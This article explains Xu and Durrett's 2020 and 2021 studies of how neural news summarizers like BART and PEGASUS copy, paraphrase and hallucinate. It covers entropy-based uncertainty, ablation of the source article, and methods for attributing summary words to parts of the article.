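# Jiacheng Xu and Greg Durrett on uncertainty and attribution in summarization models

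## How news summarizers worked in 2020

Jiacheng Xu and Greg Durrett are computer scientists who work on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In 2020 and 2021, when both were at the University of Texas at Austin, they published two studies of neural networks that summarize news articles. Xu was Durrett's doctoral student at the time and joined Salesforce AI Research in 2022, according to Xu's curriculum vitae, *Jiacheng Xu* (2025). Durrett moved to New York University in fall 2025.

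The best summarizers of the time wrote fluent English, but some of their words were wrong, and their makers could not easily tell where a given word came from. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) asked whether a summarizer's uncertainty about its next word shows when it is copying from the article and when it is producing new wording. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) asked which words of a summary depend on the article at all, and on which parts of it.

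Summarization programs fall into two broad types. An extractive summarizer picks passages out of the article, usually whole sentences, and joins them. An abstractive summarizer writes its own sentences and, like a person, may use words that the article does not contain. See, Liu and Manning (2017) pointed out in *Get To The Point* that extraction is easier, because large chunks of copied text are at least grammatical and mostly accurate. Paraphrase, generalization and the use of outside knowledge all require abstraction, but a reader cannot check an abstractive summary by finding the same sentences in the article.

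### Predicting one token at a time

The abstractive summarizers of 2020 were encoder-decoder models, neural networks in two parts. The encoder turns the article (the source) into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. The decoder then produces the summary from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step the decoder has two inputs: the encoded source and the prefix, which is the part of the summary already written. From these it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

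p(y_t | w_1, …, w_n, y_<t)

Here w_1 to w_n are the tokens of the source, y_<t is the prefix and y_t is the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the calculation until the summary ends. In practice, it usually extends several promising partial summaries in parallel and outputs the one with the best score.

Attention connects the two halves. It is a set of weights that determines how much each source word contributes to the current step. See and colleagues give the example of a summary that begins "Germany beat Argentina". The article never uses the word "beat", but the decoder can produce it by putting weight on "victorious" and "win". The prefix also matters, and sometimes it is enough by itself. After "the Prime", a model can predict "Minister" with almost no information from the article.

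Developers train a summarization model on pairs of articles and human-written reference summaries. For each position in the reference, they compute the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and they adjust the model to reduce this loss. The loss does not depend on whether the article supports the token. If a journalist's summary mentions a year that the article leaves out, predicting that year still lowers the loss.

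### Entropy

The 2020 study measured uncertainty by entropy, a standard quantity for how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is a sum over all the options, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a model has four candidate tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first contributes about 0.03 and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of 0.17 nats. If all four have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. The maximum rises with the number of options. Xu and Durrett's two models had vocabularies of 50,265 and 96,103 tokens, so their entropy would have been about 10.8 and 11.5 nats if every token was equally likely.

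Entropy doesn't depend on which option is right. A model that puts 0.97 on the wrong surname has the same entropy, 0.17 nats, as one that puts 0.97 on the right surname. High entropy is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that "said" and "announced" would both fit.

### Copying, with and without a switch

Early encoder-decoder summarizers often garbled details. In one article that See and colleagues used, Nigeria's newly elected president was confident that his administration would "thwart criminals". A model that could not copy words from the article wrote instead that the administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". It also could not write the president's name, because the name was not in its 50,000-word vocabulary.

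See and colleagues' remedy was the pointer-generator network, which had a second route to each word. At every step the network computed a number between 0 and 1, p_gen, and used it to mix two sets of probabilities:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (total attention on w in the source)

The first term is ordinary generation from the vocabulary and the second is copying. If p_gen is 0.17, the vocabulary route gives "thwart" a probability of 0.001, and 0.9 of the attention is on "thwart" in the article, then the word's final probability is about 0.75, nearly all of it from copying. A name outside the vocabulary gets zero from the first term but can still be copied through the second.

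This made copying easy to observe through p_gen. During training, p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, but it averaged only 0.17 when the network wrote summaries by itself, which means the network mostly copied. It reproduced whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written references. See and colleagues also noticed that p_gen was highest at what they called times of uncertainty: the start of a sentence, the join between two copied fragments, or a full stop that cut a copied sentence short. They did not measure that uncertainty, and the 2020 study aimed to do so.

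By 2020 the leading summarizers were BART and PEGASUS, and neither had a copy switch. Both were Transformers, networks that stack many layers of attention. They were first pre-trained on a huge body of ordinary text without summaries, then fine-tuned on example summaries.

In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to restore damaged documents, using 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. They shuffled each document's sentences and masked 30% of its tokens, replacing each missing stretch with a single symbol, whatever its length. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose a training task closer to summarization. They scored every sentence of a document by how many words it shared with the rest, selected high-scoring sentences and trained the model to write them. They removed most of these sentences from the input but left 20% in place to encourage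 copying. Their large model had 568 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

Both models copied words from the article, but a copied word came from the same vocabulary probabilities as any other word. They still used attention to the source, but it was spread across 12 decoder layers in BART and 16 in PEGASUS, with several sets of weights in each layer, and no single number replaced p_gen. An observer had to look for copying in the finished text. Xu and colleagues did this by checking whether each pair of neighbouring words in the summary (a bigram) also occurred in the article. This test is rough because a pair such as "of the" occurs in most articles anyway.

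### Two kinds of news summary

How much a model copied also depended on the summaries it had learned from. Both studies used two standard English collections, which differ sharply.

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs articles from the two outlets with the bullet-point highlights published alongside them. The version that See and colleagues used has about 287,000 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens and summaries averaging 56 tokens over three or four sentences. The summaries stay close to the source, and the opening of the article is a strong baseline. Researchers usually evaluated summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores that measure overlap with a reference summary. On ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping single words, the first three sentences of the article scored 40.3 and See and colleagues' best network scored 39.5.

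Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum to remove this shortcut. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, removed the introductory sentence from each, and used it as the reference summary. This sentence was typically written by the article's author. The references average 23 words, and the articles about 431. About 83% of the bigrams in XSum references do not occur in the article, compared with about 54% in the CNN and Daily Mail references. Using the article's first remaining sentence as the summary scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1. Even a program that was given the reference and picked the article sentence that best matched it scored only 29.8, while BART later scored 45.1.

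XSum removes the introductory sentence of each BBC article from the source text. That sentence often gives a first name, a date or a place that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. As a side effect, the model has to produce facts that aren't in the source.

### Hallucination

Researchers already knew that abstractive summaries contained errors. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, cited earlier studies that had found factual inconsistencies in up to 30% of such summaries. In one of their examples, the article dates the video game Space Invaders to the late 1970s, but the summary dates it to 1970. They also distinguished consistency from truth, because a summary can agree with its source even if the source is wrong.

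The fullest study of the problem before Xu and Durrett's work came from Google. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined a hallucination as any stretch of a summary that the source does not support. Paraphrases do not count, and neither does anything that a reader can infer from the article. They distinguished two kinds:

- An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor".
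- An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks. For the same article, a pointer-generator network renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith".

If either kind happened to be true, Maynez and colleagues called it a factual hallucination. The journalist's own summary of the Goldsmith story dated the election to 2016, which was correct but was not in the article. Researchers disagreed about whether a summarizer should be allowed to add such facts. Maynez and colleagues thought it should, if the additions were true and improved the summary.

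Under these definitions, new wording and hallucination are separate. A paraphrase made entirely of novel bigrams can be fully supported by the article, while the false description of Khan uses only terms from the article.

To find out how common hallucinations were, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test set. For each article they took five summaries, four from different models and one from the BBC journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked the words in the summary that the article didn't support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true.

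| Source of the summary | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| Narayan and colleagues' convolutional network | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer without pre-training | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 4.6% |
| Transformer with pre-training | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalist (reference) | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | not checked |

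All figures are shares of the 500 summaries in each row, and one summary can contain both kinds of hallucination.

The last row is surprising because more than three quarters of the references contained something that the article did not support, nearly always an addition from outside. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. The models had learned from summaries like these and added outside material about as often, but their additions were mostly false. Maynez and colleagues put the share of errors at over 90%, though the figures in their table are about 89% for the pre-trained model and 93 to 97% for the others. The test was strict, since a summary passed only if all three annotators judged the whole of it true. A summary with a correct addition still failed if it had a wrong name elsewhere. Training data cannot fully explain the models'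 errors, because every model also misused source material at more than twice the journalists' rate.

Maynez and colleagues argued that a problem on XSum must also be a problem on datasets with longer summaries, because longer texts are harder to write. This argument is weaker for CNN/Daily Mail, where a model can copy most of what it needs from the article.

ROUGE scores, the usual measure, correlated only weakly with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness, at 0.16 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier that estimated whether the summary followed logically from the article correlated better, at 0.43.

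The four models did not include BART or PEGASUS, the systems Xu and Durrett studied, so these percentages do not measure those systems' error rates. Zhang and colleagues had asked crowd workers to rate PEGASUS summaries, and on XSum the average equalled that of the references, 3.0 out of 5. Given what the references contain, matching them is weak evidence of faithfulness. Lewis and colleagues ran their XSum version of BART on a news story about coral reefs off Fiji, and the summary attributed the research to "a study in the journal Science". They noted that nothing in the article supported this.

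## The 2020 study: uncertainty, copying and new wording

Xu and colleagues presented their study in November 2020 as a short paper at EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing. They used the large public versions of BART and PEGASUS rather than training their own models. Each came in two versions, one fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail and one on XSum, which gave them four summarizers. They had each summarizer write summaries and recorded the probabilities behind every token. Their main comparison uses 10,000 of these token predictions per summarizer. *Code for "Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty"* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020) caps the summaries at 30 tokens for XSum and 80 for CNN/Daily Mail.

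### Entropy without the tail

A summarizer gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including thousands that make no sense in context. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had shown in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that when a program picks tokens at random, the tens of thousands of unlikely ones together come up often enough to make the text incoherent, even though each is rare. They proposed picking only from the "nucleus", the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.

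Xu and colleagues made the same cut before measuring entropy:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Keep the smallest set from the top whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95.
3. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Compute the entropy of the result.

They did this mainly to compare the two models fairly. PEGASUS has almost twice as many tokens to choose from as BART, which by itself tends to raise its entropy. If both models give one token a probability of 0.96 and spread the other 0.04 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, the full entropy is 0.60 nats for BART and 0.63 for PEGASUS. Nearly all of it comes from tokens that neither model would realistically produce. After the cut, only one token remains and both entropies are zero. However, the measure no longer separates a fairly confident prediction from an extremely confident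 one.

### Copied and new word pairs

Xu and colleagues sorted the steps with their word-pair test, treating pairs found in the article as copied and all others as novel. They used whole words, so a pair could take more than two steps to write.

| Dataset | Word pair | Median entropy (nats) | Equally likely options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Copied | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Novel | 2.27 | 9.7 |
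| XSum | Copied | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| XSum | Novel | 1.75 | 5.8 |

The last column is e^H, the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. When a CNN/Daily Mail summarizer copied, it was typically about as uncertain as a random choice between two or three tokens, compared with nearly ten when it produced new wording.

Xu and colleagues described this as a strong correlation, but they supported it with histograms and medians and did not give a correlation coefficient. The difference is clear on CNN/Daily Mail, where new wording had 3.7 times as many effective options as copying. On XSum the ratio is only 1.7, and the two groups overlap heavily. The median entropy there was 1.75 for novel pairs and 1.20 for copied pairs.

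The models were also less uncertain when producing new wording on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail. One plausible reason is that most word pairs in XSum's reference summaries don't appear in the article, so a model fine-tuned on them learns to paraphrase routinely. A CNN/Daily Mail model mostly copies stretches of the article with small cuts, and it may depart from them mainly where it has no obvious continuation.

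The word-pair test can misclassify both novel and matching pairs. If an article mentions "the injured driver" and the summary has "the driver", the test counts the pair as novel, although the model only left out a word. A model may also produce a matching pair without using the article. Xu and Durrett later found that BART predicted "Khan" after "Sadiq" with a probability of 0.99 even without the source. Their 2021 paper described such comparisons of article and summary text as "shallow".

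The study didn't label tokens as faithful or hallucinated either, so its medians can't show whether uncertain words are more often false. They describe only where the wording came from, as far as word pairs can indicate it.

### Position in the sentence

All four summarizers were most uncertain at the start of a sentence and least uncertain at the end. On CNN/Daily Mail, entropy fell below 2 nats after the first 20% of a sentence's tokens, but on XSum it began to drop considerably only after about 80%.

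After reading some of the summaries, Xu and colleagues proposed an explanation. A CNN/Daily Mail summarizer makes a few uncertain choices about which article sentence to use, then copies that sentence with little uncertainty. An XSum summarizer combines material from different parts of the article into a single sentence, so it keeps choosing content almost to the end.

This fits what See and colleagues had noticed about the copy switch in their pointer-generator network. The early drop appears only on CNN/Daily Mail, which supports the copying explanation. Sentences probably also become more predictable as they go on, because grammar and the words so far rule out more continuations, but that would affect both datasets. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had counted how often a run of low-uncertainty tokens came from one article sentence.

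PEGASUS made more copying choices with an entropy below 1 nat than BART did, and it was much less uncertain at the start of sentences. It also produced more of its new wording with low entropy, especially on XSum. Xu and colleagues took this to mean that PEGASUS was more confident about what to discuss next. Its larger vocabulary can't explain the lower entropy, since a larger vocabulary should raise entropy if anything.

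Pre-training may explain PEGASUS's greater confidence, because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately encouraged the model to copy. The 2020 paper doesn't examine this. Greater confidence did not bring a clear gain in quality on CNN/Daily Mail, where PEGASUS had a ROUGE-1 score of 44.17 and BART had 44.16.

### Grammar and uncertainty

Sentence position is a coarse measure, so Xu and colleagues also looked at grammatical structure, using PEGASUS summaries only. They ran a parser, a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases, and wrote its output as brackets. A short sentence might look like this:

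((New York) (elected (a mayor)))

The syntactic distance between two neighbouring words is the number of brackets between them. It is 0 between "New" and "York", 2 between "York" and "elected", and 1 between "elected" and "a". Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*, where they trained a network to estimate such distances from unannotated text. Counting brackets is a simpler version of the idea.

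Xu and colleagues expected a large distance to mark a point where the model has more freedom, and the results supported this. Entropy was usually low when a word was in the same phrase as the one before it. It tended to rise when a word opened a new phrase, and it rose more as the distance grew. For example, after "New", the model may copy "York" from the article. At the end of a phrase, it could continue in many ways or skip the article's next phrase.

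They plotted the percentage change in entropy from one token to the next, which exaggerates some differences. A rise from 0.05 to 0.5 nats is a 900% increase, yet the model is fairly confident at both points.

Individual phrases show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues measured entropies of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.01 nats for the three words in "16 felony counts", and 0.1 for the number in "April 3". By contrast, the clause "who has not been identified" averaged 2.2 nats, and "the game that changed the game", the second half of a football headline, averaged 3.1. The low-entropy phrases were mostly short and factual, and often contained numbers.

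Low entropy inside a phrase can come from the article or from the model's general knowledge, and the bracket count doesn't distinguish them. "April" could precede any of 30 numbers, and a model with no other information would have an entropy of about 3.4 nats. An entropy of 0.1 therefore suggests that something else, most likely the article, had narrowed the choice. The source is less clear for "New York". *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "New" often has many possible successors even within one text. However, in a story about Wall Street, a model could probably guess "York" from general knowledge.

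### Attention and the read-off mechanism

In the last part of the study, Xu and colleagues examined how the article gives rise to these patterns by looking at the decoder's attention to it. Each decoder layer has 16 attention heads, each with its own weights, which makes 192 heads in BART and 256 in PEGASUS. At each step, the researchers summed the weights across all heads and layers to get one total for each token in the article.

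Much of this attention falls on full stops and other tokens that carry little information. To filter these out, Xu and colleagues counted the steps at which each source token's total exceeded a threshold, then ignored the 5% of tokens with the highest counts. They took the idea from tf-idf, a text-search method that gives less weight to words found in many documents. The filter could also remove a word that matters throughout the summary, such as the main person's name.

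They then computed the entropy of the attention, which is low when a few source tokens receive most of the weight. Attention entropy was lowest where predictions were most confident, with prediction entropy between 0 and 0.5 nats. It rose with prediction entropy up to about 1.5 nats and then levelled off, except for BART on CNN/Daily Mail, where it kept rising. Each point in this comparison is an average over many steps, so the relationship is probably much looser for single tokens.

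To find out which words received the attention, Xu and colleagues looked at the word about to be written in the summary, the two words before it and the one after it. For each, they added up the attention on all its occurrences in the article. When prediction entropy was low, attention was concentrated on a few tokens, including the word just written and the word about to be written.

From this they suggested that if, for example, the article contains "16 felony counts" and the summary so far ends in "16 felony", the model uses attention to locate "felony" in the article and "reads off" the next word, "counts", as its output.

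Some of the decline in attention at high entropy follows from how they measured it, and would appear even if the model never used the read-off mechanism. If the next word does not occur in the article, the attention on its occurrences is zero by definition. Such words are always part of novel pairs, which tend to have high entropy.

The evidence is also correlational, and Xu and colleagues wrote that concentrated attention was probably not "causing" the low entropy. Researchers already had doubts about attention as an explanation. According to *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019), the examples that papers print to illustrate attention are typically cherry-picked. Averaging over many steps avoids that problem, but adding up all the heads hides the differences between them. In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*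 (2019), Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues had found that some heads specialize in particular kinds of input.

Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, recorded which source word received the most attention from each head in BART. In the top layers it was often the word BART was about to write, while in the bottom layers it was more often some other important word. The 2020 study used a sum that combines the two, so it doesn't show this difference.

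Cao and Wang also changed the attention directly, which is a better test of cause and effect. They trained a separate program to mark the important words in an article, then blocked selected attention heads from attending to anything else. BART's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 44.2 to 45.5, though its ROUGE-2 score on XSum hardly changed. Attention to the source therefore affects what BART writes, at least where copying is common. The experiment did not test whether BART finds the previous word in the article and copies the word after it.

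*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) later described a mechanism in language models very similar to the one Xu and colleagues had proposed. It involves pairs of attention heads. The first head stores with each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, uses these records to find where the current token occurred earlier, attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely as the next output. An induction head attends to the token to be copied, whereas the 2020 study also found attention on the word before it.

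Researchers have since disabled such heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports that two small models without their induction heads predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A larger model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, disabled the 32 attention heads most responsible for copying single tokens in the language model Llama-2-7b, then asked it to repeat a sentence. The model paraphrased the sentence, turning "in many cases" into "many times". They traced this to a second group of heads that copy the meaning of whole words. If summarizers have similar heads, a novel word pair may depend on the article just as much as a copied one. The experiments make the read-off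 mechanism more plausible for BART and PEGASUS but do not confirm it, because they used language models without a separate encoder.

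## The 2021 study: which words depend on the source

A model can predict a word with low entropy whether the word comes from the article or from general knowledge. To tell the two apart, Xu and Durrett removed the article and checked whether the prediction changed. They presented this work in August 2021 at ACL-IJCNLP, another major conference on natural language processing.

Their method has two stages. Ablation sorts the tokens of a finished summary by what the model needed to predict them. Attribution then takes the tokens that depended on the article and scores parts of the article by how much they contributed to predicting those tokens.

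This time they studied only BART. Its pre-trained and fine-tuned versions split text into the same tokens, so their predictions are easy to compare. They expected PEGASUS to behave roughly the same way, although they had found it more confident than BART in the 2020 study.

### Taking the article away

BART first summarizes the whole article. The researchers then go back to each token of that summary and compute the prediction again under different conditions, always with the same prefix:

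- The full model (S_full) is the fine-tuned summarizer with the whole article.
- The no-source summarizer (S_∅) is the same network without the article.
- The plain language model (LM_∅) is BART before fine-tuning, also without the article.

If the no-source summarizer makes the same prediction as the full model, the prefix was enough to produce it. If the plain language model also makes the same prediction, it didn't depend on fine-tuning either. The comparison requires no reference summaries or further training.

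Xu and Durrett measured agreement by the L1 distance between two sets of probabilities:

D(P, Q) = Σ |p_i − q_i|

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and p_i and q_i are the two probabilities of token i. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if they have no token in common. The KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is more commonly used, but Xu and Durrett found it very unstable with such a large vocabulary because it has no upper limit. Suppose the full model gives a token a probability of 0.99. If the no-source summarizer gives it a probability of one in a million, that token alone adds 13.7 nats to the divergence, and at one in a billion it adds 20.5. The no-source summarizer would almost never pick the token in either case, and the L1 distance is close to 2 in both.

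Their main example is another story about Zac Goldsmith's campaign for mayor of London. In BART's summary, David Cameron urged Londoners to vote Conservative in the mayoral election and called Labour's Sadiq Khan "Jeremy Corbyn's man". Xu and Durrett gave the probabilities of four words in the summary. The distances in the last column are calculated from these rounded probabilities.

| Next word | Plain language model | Full model | L1 distance |
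|---|---|---|---|
| "Khan", after "Sadiq" | 0.99 | 0.99 | at most 0.02 |
| "for", after "vote" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| "mayoral" | 0.01 | 0.56 | at least 1.10 |
| "Cameron", after "David" | 0.01 | 0.99 | at least 1.96 |

The minimum for "Cameron" is twice the difference of 0.98, because any probability one word gains must come from others. The no-source summarizer gave each of the four words the same probability as the plain language model did.

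For Khan's name, the article mattered one step earlier, at the start of "Sadiq", where the probability was 0.01 without the article and 0.97 with it. According to Xu and Durrett, BART did not strictly copy "mayoral" from anywhere, but the word became likely only when the model had the article.

### A map of predictions

Xu and Durrett plotted each token as a point on a map and marked out four regions. A point's horizontal position is the distance between the plain language model and the full model for that token, and its vertical position is the distance between the no-source summarizer and the full model.

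| Region | Distance, plain language model | Distance, no-source summarizer | Share of XSum tokens | Most common kinds of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-dependent | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6% | nouns (20.3%), verbs (15.9%) |
| Language-model-like | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6% | prepositions (28.6%), determiners such as "the" (21.1%) |
| Pre-training bias | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5% | proper nouns (37.0%) |
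| Fine-tuning bias | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1% | auxiliary verbs (31.6%), nouns (23.7%) |

The remaining 8% or so fall between the regions. The language-model-like tokens are mostly function words, but they also include "Nations" after "United" and "Obama" after "Barack".

About 70% of the tokens in XSum summaries depended on the article, even though most word pairs in XSum's reference summaries do not appear in the article, so new wording can still depend on the source.

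The 70% can include words that BART could have guessed without the article. Xu and Durrett set the boundaries by inspection, and 0.5 is a low threshold. If the full model gives a word a probability of 0.95 and both models without the article give it 0.65, each distance is at least 0.6 and the token counts as source-dependent, even though all three models would have picked the same word. Xu and Durrett wrote that the exact boundaries had little effect, since many points lie in the corners or along the edges of the map.

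They also ran the summarizer on each sentence of the article by itself and recorded the highest probability any one sentence gave each token. For three quarters of the tokens, this was at least 0.95 on CNN/Daily Mail, but only at least 0.69 on XSum. This supports the 2020 study's explanation that CNN/Daily Mail summarizers mostly copy one sentence at a time. Xu and Durrett called a token "context-hard" if no single sentence made it likely.

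### Does the comparison work without an article?

One objection is that the BART summarizer always had an article during fine-tuning, so its predictions without one may be poor simply because it was never trained to work that way.

Xu and Durrett based the method on the explicit assumption that if a model with partial input nearly reproduces the full model's probabilities, that input is sufficient to explain the prediction, though perhaps not necessary. They accepted that the full model might make the same prediction in a different way. For example, BART might use the article when it writes "Khan", even though the prefix would have been enough.

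The objection is weak when the predictions agree. A badly disrupted model is unlikely to match the full model's probabilities by accident, so the figure of 17.6% for language-model-like tokens is fairly reliable. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either the missing information or the unfamiliar input could cause it. The plain language model helps somewhat, since a source-dependent token must differ from its prediction too. But that model was never fine-tuned to write summaries, so it may fail to predict words that a summarizer could predict from the prefix, and the 69.6% figure may be too high as a result.

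As a check, Xu and Durrett fine-tuned another copy of BART to write the reference summaries without the article, so that an empty input was normal for it. Its most likely token matched that of the no-source summarizer in 55% of cases. They considered this high and expected the two models to differ on source-dependent tokens, where both have to guess. However, they did not report the agreement for each region, so the 55% does not show how much of the disagreement came from such guesses. They could have tested the objection directly by redrawing the map with the new model in place of the no-source summarizer.

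### Memorized text

The two small regions contain predictions that only one stage of training can explain. Xu and Durrett treated them as signs of memorization.

In the pre-training region, the plain language model's predictions agree with the full model's, but the no-source summarizer's don't. One CNN/Daily Mail summary begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". The plain language model gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99 as the next word, and the full model gave it 0.80. The no-source summarizer instead gave 0.99 to "Min", the first piece of "Minogue". There is more than one famous Kylie, so 0.99 is suspiciously high for a model without access to the article. In another summary, a footballer called Mason joined the England squad after Adam Lallana withdrew. The plain language model gave 0.96 to the first letter of "Lallana", though nothing in the prefix apart from "Adam" points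 to him.

BART might have seen these stories during pre-training. To see whether this was plausible, Xu and Durrett searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that developers had used to train several language models. They limited the search to CNN and Daily Mail pages from March to May 2015, because the validation and test articles in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset date from March and April of that year. They counted a match if a page shared more than three seven-word sequences with a reference summary. They found matches for 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%) and 442 of the 13,368 validation examples (3.31%). When they inspected the matches, over 90% contained large parts of the reference summary.

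Xu and Durrett thought they had more likely undercounted the overlap than overcounted it, because they had searched only two websites and three months. The overlap is also a problem for anyone who uses the dataset as a test, since a model may have already seen some of the answers. It is less convincing as an explanation of the Jenner and Lallana predictions, because Xu and Durrett could not verify exactly what BART had trained on and did not show that the suspicious predictions came from the matching articles. They mentioned another possibility, that the plain language model had learned which names often occur together and fine-tuning had erased some of this knowledge.

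The missing article could also be partly responsible. An XSum summarizer, trained on different summaries, also gave "Min" a probability of 0.99 without its source, so the mistake was not specific to CNN/Daily Mail training. Removing the input may have disrupted both summarizers in the same way.

The evidence from the fine-tuning region is more direct, because researchers can count phrases in the training summaries. The phrase "in our series of letters from African journalists" opens 0.5% of XSum summaries. The word "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time in XSum, compared with 2.6% in CNN/Daily Mail. The region also contains "Britain's" and a BBC way of writing sums of money in pounds. Across all word pairs in the region, the second word followed the first 16.2% of the time in XSum and 6.0% in CNN/Daily Mail. These patterns are mostly habits of style, and a summarizer that has learned them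 can begin a sentence like a BBC journalist without using much of the article.

### Tracing words to the article

For source-dependent tokens, Xu and Durrett went on to ask which parts of the article mattered. They compared four existing methods, each of which gives every token in the article a score:

- Occlusion hides one token at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted word changes.
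- Attention uses the decoder's own weights, here combined across the heads of the last layer only.
- Input gradient calculates how strongly the prediction would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token, then multiplies the result by those numbers.
- Integrated gradients repeats the gradient calculation at several points between a blank input and the real article and adds up the results. This helps when the model is already so certain that a tiny change to the real article has almost no effect.

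Xu and Durrett scored only the article and left out the prefix, because the most recent words of a summary are always relevant and tend to obscure everything else.

Different methods highlight different words, and a highlighted word may look convincing without having affected the model. Xu and Durrett therefore tested the methods by changing the article. They showed BART only the top-ranked tokens or hid only those tokens, and did the same with whole sentences. If a method has found the right material, showing it should make the original word likely again, and hiding it should make that word less likely. When they hid or showed a token, they did the same to neighbouring pieces of words, because leaving "berry" visible would reveal "Burberry".

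The London example shows why Xu and Durrett needed to test both showing a token alone and hiding it from the full article. Showing BART only "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" from 0.01 to 0.90, but hiding it left the probability at 0.99, presumably because other clues remained. For the start of "Sadiq", showing only "Khan" had no effect, but hiding it reduced the probability from 0.97 to 0.38. The token that occlusion ranked highest for "mayoral", the number "100", had no effect in either test.

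The passage that Xu and Durrett printed mentions "the prime minister" without naming him. If the rest of the article doesn't name him either, BART combined the article's mention of the office with what it had learned in training to produce "Cameron", and the word would still count as source-dependent.

The full comparison used source-dependent tokens from XSum and measured the loss on the word BART had originally predicted. This loss averaged 4.61 with no article and 0.92 with the full article, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 1% and 40%. The table gives the average change in loss from these starting points, over 1 to 16 tokens or 1 to 4 sentences. A larger number is better in every column.

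| Method | Showing tokens | Hiding tokens | Showing sentences | Removing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.75 | 1.39 | 3.26 | 1.30 |
| Input gradient | 1.58 | 1.24 | 3.19 | 1.20 |
| Attention | 1.47 | 1.24 | 3.12 | 1.14 |
| Occlusion | 1.27 | 1.12 | 3.19 | 1.28 |
| Start of the article | 0.79 | 0.13 | 2.63 | 0.63 |
| Random choice | 0.57 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 0.35 |

Integrated gradients had the best average in all four tests. Its lead was clear for tokens but very small for sentences, where occlusion did better in several individual comparisons. For example, displaying four sentences selected by occlusion lowered the loss to 1.09, compared with 1.17 for integrated gradients.

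Whole sentences were far more useful to BART than isolated words. The best 16 tokens reduced the loss to 2.08, a typical probability of about 12%. Four sentences selected by integrated gradients raised that probability to about 31%. XSum articles average about 20 sentences, according to Narayan and colleagues, so a fifth of the article was enough to recover most of the prediction.

In the test that hides tokens, part of the measured effect apparently has nothing to do with finding the right words, because scattered gaps disrupt BART wherever they fall. Hiding 16 random tokens raised the loss to 2.89, almost as high as hiding the 16 that occlusion ranked highest (2.98). Hiding the first 16 tokens of the article raised it only to 1.21. Xu and Durrett were reassured that the realistic and unrealistic tests gave similar results, and the order of the methods is similar in both. In their conference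 slides, they judged attribution methods to be "fine for many cases, but still a long way to go".

Occlusion was also slow, because it has to run the model once for every token in the article. Xu and Durrett cut its running time by 97% by first finding the two most useful sentences and then scoring only the tokens in them. The shortcut was slightly more accurate in the one test they reported, but it does not suit words that depend on several sentences together.

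### Combining sentences

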